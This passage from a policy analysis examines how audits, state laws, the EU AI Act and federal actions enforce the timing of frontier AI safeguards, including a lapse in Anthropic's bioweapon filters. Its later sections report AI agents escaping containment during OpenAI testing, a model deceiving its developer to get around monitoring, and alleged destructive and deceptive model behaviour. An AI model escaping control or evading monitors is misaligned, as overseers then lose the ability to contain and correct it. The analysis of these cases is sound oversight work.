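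A fixed list of controls can become a box-ticking exercise, and staff may keep following it after the danger has changed. The company would therefore need to revise the list as it adds products, and let auditors check for problems it doesn't cover.

### Eleven months without filters

Checking every route to a model is worthwhile because a developer can miss one, as Anthropic did for eleven months. The company disclosed the gap in an August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with its stronger biological weapons filters, until April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

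A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations. An auditor who read only the filter's log would have seen no sign of trouble, because a filter that isn't running records no failures. The auditor would have needed to compare the log with a count of exchanges from another system. The platforms were handling about 12 million exchanges a month, and the filter had no record of them.

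Sending one test request through each route would have exposed the gap immediately, provided that the list of routes was complete. Randomly sampling the company's traffic would have been less reliable. If 1% of exchanges had bypassed the filter, a sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.01% had bypassed it, the auditor would have needed a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance.

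Anthropic later used one of its models to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps that it didn't know about.

Whether the gap broke Anthropic's policy depends partly on whether the policy let the company exempt these contractors. A compliance reviewer could have asked Anthropic to show when and why it had approved an exemption. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, so it could hardly have deliberately approved an exemption for it.

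### What developers have commissioned

Anthropic has promised to commission, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments. It had made this promise by 2025, so at least one review should be complete by now, but it doesn't appear to have published a result. The July 2026 version of its policy does not commit it to publishing one. G42 has also committed to compliance reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues.

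Anthropic limits this review to procedure and leaves out "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right officer had approved the safeguards without checking whether they worked or covered the contractor platforms.

Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are easier to find. They are closer to adequacy reviews, because the reviewer assesses the company's argument that a risk is low. METR has published at least three:

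- In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It saw drafts with and without redactions, and obtained more evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. It judged the redactions justified on balance.
- In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version.
- In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's first full Risk Report that covered automated research. Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk as very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this, and kept that verdict in an updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

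The May verdict shows that a reviewer invited by a company can reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it. But METR published its verdict more than two months after the Risk Report and had examined only one section of it. The February report did not cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so METR's review was unlikely to uncover the missing filters. In August, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

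Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review below that bar, but The Next Web reported that the Trust had not done so by mid-August.

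Even a required review can come after the decision it concerns. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before sharing it with the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week after that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's. Its reviewers have more freedom than OpenAI's outside testers, since they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

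METR's assessment of four developers in early 2026 covered a wider range of internal systems. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations and tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026. The assessment concerns how dangerous the companies' internal AI agents could be and doesn't establish whether each company followed its framework.

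### Illinois's audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own published framework. As in California, the framework must cover the review of safeguards before a model is released or used extensively inside the company. If the framework promises a particular safeguard before release, the auditor can check whether it was in place, but a vague framework leaves much less to test.

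Auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. Their report must describe any material breaches, assess the company's internal controls, explain the methods they used and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and the report itself, with redactions where necessary.

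*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer that skips the audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums would matter to a company with just over $500 million in revenue, but the largest developers could pay them easily and may worry more about publishing an audit report that describes a breach.

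The Act has three weaknesses as a check on timing. Auditors must report whether a company has "substantially complied" and describe "material deviations", so they could treat a safeguard added ten days late as too minor to mention. The duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as the audits, so auditors don't have to examine whether earlier launches met that duty. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. If a company released a model in January 2028 and received the audit report that December, the public might not see the report until January 2029.

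A federal rule could eventually replace the state audit. Under an earlier version of the Illinois bill, developers could comply by meeting a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, as long as it required independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### The White House accord

Federal audits are so far voluntary. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that included a promise to work with outside evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

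The auditors will therefore be under contract a month before the standards are due. They can use that month to learn the companies' systems and collect records, but each company could also agree on a narrow scope with its auditor before the standards exist. Companies could avoid this by requiring in the contract that the auditor apply the standards once they are ready.

Signing a contract by 31 December would meet the deadline but would not show that any safeguard was in place on time. To show that, auditors would need access to logs and freedom to report their findings. The accord could still bring audits to these companies a year before Illinois requires them, and those audits could cover 2027 launches that an Illinois auditor might never examine.

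### Objections and remedies

Companies have reason to worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, recording which files each one opens, dividing the work so no reviewer sees everything, and keeping the most sensitive material in a supervised room. A review of timing also requires less confidential information than a model evaluation. The auditor needs to know when a filter started and which traffic it covered, but usually doesn't need the model's weights or the filter's private rules.

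Reviews also require money and staff time, and some of this burden is the same for a small company as for a large one. Illinois therefore exempts smaller developers. A large company can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and checking its own records first. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one. Companies do most of the work of setting up controls in the first year, so later reviews should be cheaper.

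A more serious objection is that companies pay their own auditors. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, and a small firm with one large client has a stronger reason than a Big Four firm. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one the following year. Concern for their reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict, since approval from an auditor known for approving everything is worth little.

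Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, to make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also want an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the financial auditors of American public companies. They call for new ways of paying auditors, such as having developers pay into a common fund and the oversight body assign the auditors, so that no company could drop an auditor for being strict. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they may benefit from the demand their recommendations would create, but these measures would also restrict their business.

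Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the August Risk Report was faithful to them. The Next Web reported that the model took 24 minutes and criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Such a fast search could help an auditor find records that don't match, but it isn't an independent review, because Anthropic trained the model, chose its instructions and controlled what it could read.

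Employees may also hold back in interviews, especially at OpenAI after the October dismissals. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and clear rules about what staff may tell a reviewer. System logs also help, because an auditor who can read them relies less on what employees are willing to say.

A favourable review can do harm if it is wrong or if people read too much into it. Customers and legislators might relax because a company "passed", even if the reviewer saw only its policies and organisation chart. Auditors can limit this risk by stating the period they covered, the records they saw and the level of assurance they reached. They should also be free to answer "could not determine". Under OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" rule, they may often be unable to determine whether a safeguard was good enough, even when the dates are clear. They could then report quality and timing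 separately, giving the date each safeguard started and the date of the step that depended on it, and noting even delays that seemed too small to matter.

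## How laws and governments enforce the order

An auditor can report that a safeguard came late, but only a government or a court can fine the company or stop a release. California and the European Union already have laws that affect this timing, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require certain documents by the time of release, but none requires official approval beforehand. Their rules on training and internal use are looser.

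### California

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Four parts of the text that the California Legislature passed bear on timing:

- A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the review of safeguards before release or extensive internal use.
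- By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
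- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

The deadline for the report is the easiest of these to enforce, because anyone can see when a model came out and when the report appeared. The law also partly settles whether a preview is a release. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the product. The law makes an exception for access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model, and a company could try to claim this exception for a public preview by saying, as Google did of Gemini 2.5 Pro, that it was collecting feedback. That argument would be hard to defend for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

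The rule for updated models is weaker because developers have some say in whether a new report is due. Each developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need one.

SB 53 doesn't set a date by which any particular safeguard must work. Launching a model without a filter breaks the law if the company's framework promised to have one running before release, but may be legal otherwise. The framework must cover the theft of unreleased weights and the danger that a model in internal use will get around oversight, but the company doesn't have to report anything to the state when it starts training.

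Companies send the summaries on internal use after that use begins, so a company on the three-month schedule could start using a model the day after sending one summary and not mention it until the next. The summaries are confidential, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late changes to the bill cut back the risk assessments for internal models and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

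Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. The Act doesn't specify whether ten days without a required safeguard counts as one violation or ten. The attorney general can't settle the question by regulation, because the final bill removed that power. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told legislators about the removal in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters.

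The Act does not let the state halt a launch or a training run, or routinely inspect a company's records. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but it has no general duty to keep the logs that would show when a filter started running. The attorney general can still issue a subpoena, as he did to OpenAI in September.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

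### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the Act closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines.

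New York's RAISE Act sets the same main deadline as California's law. Developers must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially modified model (quoted in IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Large developers must also have a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Companies that only use other developers' models, or build products on them, are exempt (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

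The New York and California laws differ more in enforcement. New York is creating an office for the RAISE Act inside its Department of Financial Services, funded partly by the large developers it oversees. The office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general and can adopt rules to implement the Act. These rules could, for example, define a "substantially modified" model or require companies to give the dates of their tests. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

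### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, so this duty can begin before training ends. The company must also assess and reduce serious risks and protect the model against theft.

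Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety chapter, which has more precise deadlines than either American law:

- The company must complete its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the European market. The Commission's AI Office must receive the framework within five business days of its completion.
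- The AI Office must receive a Model Report, which covers the model's risks and safeguards, by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim one first.
- The company may proceed with development, release or use only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

The last rule applies earlier than any in California or New York, because it covers training and internal use as well as release. But the company makes the judgment itself, using criteria from its own framework. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that EU law covered OpenAI's July prototype, which the company never meant to release. The case for applying the law to development is stronger when a company later sells the model.

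The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to add safeguards or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, compared with California's $1 million penalty.

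Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). This group includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, whose safety documents appeared weeks after release.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Framework must cover security of unreleased weights | Same as California | Notify the Commission; under the Code, proceed only if risks are acceptable |
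| Internal use | Follow the framework; send periodic summaries to the state | Follow the framework | Under the Code, proceed only if risks are acceptable; purely internal models may be exempt |
| Release | Public report by release | Public report by release | Under the Code, framework two weeks before and Model Report by release |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | New office and attorney general | AI Office |
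| Records available | Published documents, incident reports and internal-use summaries; others by subpoena | Published documents and incident reports | Documents, information and access to the model |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The invented company from earlier published its system card 14 days after release, which would break California's rule. That delay is about ten business days, so the company could still comply with the EU's Code if it had sent the AI Office an interim report by launch day. The company also let staff use a dangerous model without the promised safeguards for ten days after the determination. California could penalise it if the promise was in the company's legal framework. The EU might have a case even without a promise, because the AI Act requires companies to reduce serious risks.

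### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

California and New York make a company's promises legally binding, so the company largely decides what the law requires of it. If two California developers each started using a dangerous model internally ten days before their monitoring worked, the one whose framework promised to have monitoring first could owe up to $1 million. The other, which promised only to "consider appropriate monitoring", would probably owe nothing. Developers therefore have a reason to word their frameworks vaguely.

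SB 53 requires a company's framework to address ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, and the law sets no minimum standard.

The company can also amend its framework. California requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the change can take effect before it is published. For up to a month, the framework on the company's website might not be the one it is following. An outsider who compared a launch with the published text could accuse the company of breaking a rule it had already dropped. An amendment probably wouldn't excuse an earlier breach, since the company had to comply with the version in force at the time.

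In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the US Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers could see whether companies were keeping their own commitments. A government standard would stop a company from choosing an easy rule, but a regulator would still need dated records to tell whether the company had met the standard in time.

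A common objection to writing fixed technical rules into law is that they would soon be out of date, and recent experience supports it. OpenAI had to replace one of its hacking tests while it was assessing Astra. A law that named the old test would have required companies to keep running it after it had stopped being very informative. Legislation is also slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect, and in the meantime OpenAI released a model that it rated Critical for hacking. California's legislators expected even their definition of a frontier model to become outdated, so they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year.

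This is a good argument against writing particular tests or filters into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring a set order of events. Recording the date of each determination and publishing a relaxed rule before relying on it would still be useful as models improve. A legislature could write those duties into law and leave the choice of tests to the companies or to a regulator that can revise its rules quickly.

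The EU has gone partway towards this. The AI Act sets a broad duty to reduce serious risks, the Code fills in the detail, and the AI Office can challenge a company whose framework is too weak. The drawback is that a company can follow its own framework faithfully and still not know whether the AI Office will think it did enough.

### The federal route

The US has no general law on when safeguards must be ready, but in 2026 the government became closely involved in the release of particular models. An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June created a voluntary review. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a company can give the government up to 30 days to assess a "covered frontier model" before sharing it with trusted partners, and the public usually gets access later still. The original proposal was for 90 days. Officials use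 classified tests to decide which models are covered.

Thirty days would be ten times as long as Apollo Research had with Astra. Early access gives the government time to look for dangers but doesn't require the company to fix them. Under Section 3(c), the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order still lays the groundwork for a mandatory system by creating an official benchmark for dangerous abilities.

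Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power: export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The directive also covered the company's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use in a way the two state laws do not. The government lifted the controls on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards.

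For those 19 days, the government required safeguards to come first and enforced that order more directly than any statute had. The models stayed offline until Anthropic agreed to the safeguards. But people had already been using both models, and the government had published no standard that Anthropic could have met before launch.

In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, described the controls as unprecedented. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless" and thought it rested on disputed technical facts and personal conflicts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against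 political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He had reason for concern, because Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court at the time.

OpenAI's next launch suggests that the action against Anthropic influenced other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that a company can hardly treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits set by Congress.

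The administration reportedly finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, lists some of what was still unclear: which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point could affect outside testing, since the UK AI Security Institute is part of a foreign government.

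Defenders of this approach can say that officials may need to act within days when a model has dangerous hacking skills, and that companies could train their models to pass a published test. These reasons could justify keeping the test questions secret, but they don't explain why the public can't know which models need review or when a review began and ended. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether the government finished its tests before it cleared GPT-5.6.

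### Must approval come first?

Three proposals in Congress would give the government a clearer legal basis for blocking dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, but they differ on what must happen before release:

| Proposal | Before release | Before internal use |
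|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The government must approve an advanced model | No equivalent reported |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators test the model against official standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Government evaluators test the model |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No equivalent reported |

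An approval rule would make timing much easier to check. Under the MONITOR Act, anyone could compare the date of approval with the date of release, and a company that launched early would have broken the law even if its safeguards were excellent. Under a blocking power, by contrast, a company can go ahead unless the government acts in time. However, an approval rule could let a slow or politically motivated regulator hold back a safe model indefinitely.

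The SAFE AI Act would cover more of a model's life cycle. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a specified level of human oversight. Both powers could matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where the agents escaped during testing, before release and before most staff had access to the prototype. An evaluation just before internal deployment could have come too late.

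None of the three proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with support from both parties, is still a discussion draft. It would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model. Those powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would apply from the middle of 2028.

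### The enforcement record

By early December 2026, no government or court appeared to have fined a frontier developer, or formally found against one, for putting a safeguard in place too late. New York's law had not taken effect, and the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months. The main government actions with some bearing on timing were these:

| Action in 2026 | Subject | Position in early December |
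|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's export controls, 12 June | Two Anthropic models already in use | Lifted on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards |
| California's investigation of OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach | Led to a subpoena in September |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, reported in September | Cybersecurity practices at OpenAI and other developers | No published finding |
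| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, 16 November | Developing and testing models without adequate safeguards | Undecided |

The federal inquiry is the least certain item. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described it as a reported investigation that was likely to escalate. Advocacy groups have also accused OpenAI and SpaceXAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex and several later models, but their complaints don't establish a violation.

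California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest to testing whether safeguards must be in place before a gated step. Attorney General Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, but "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards when it trains and experiments with them. The state also alleges that the company assured the public it kept such tests under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

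OpenAI can reasonably answer that a company has to switch off a model's refusals to find out how dangerous the model is, so missing refusals don't show that a test was reckless. The state has a better argument about isolation and monitoring, because OpenAI could have kept both in place during the test without weakening the result.

The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. That choice may avoid the problem of companies writing their own rules. To win under SB 53 for a missing safeguard, the state would usually have to find a promise in OpenAI's legal framework that the company broke. For a nuisance claim, it would have to show that the company's conduct unreasonably harmed or endangered the public, whatever the company had promised. The state can also seek a court order changing how OpenAI runs its tests, while SB 53 provides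 only for a fine. But nuisance law sets no timetable, so a court could decide that OpenAI's testing was unreasonable without saying when each safeguard should have been ready.

A lawsuit can also reveal records, as Musk's did with the safety committee's requests for delay. If California's case goes ahead, the state can ask for the monitoring logs, alerts and internal messages from the weeks before the breach, and question the people who let the tests resume on 7 July. A settlement could end the case before any of that evidence is revealed.
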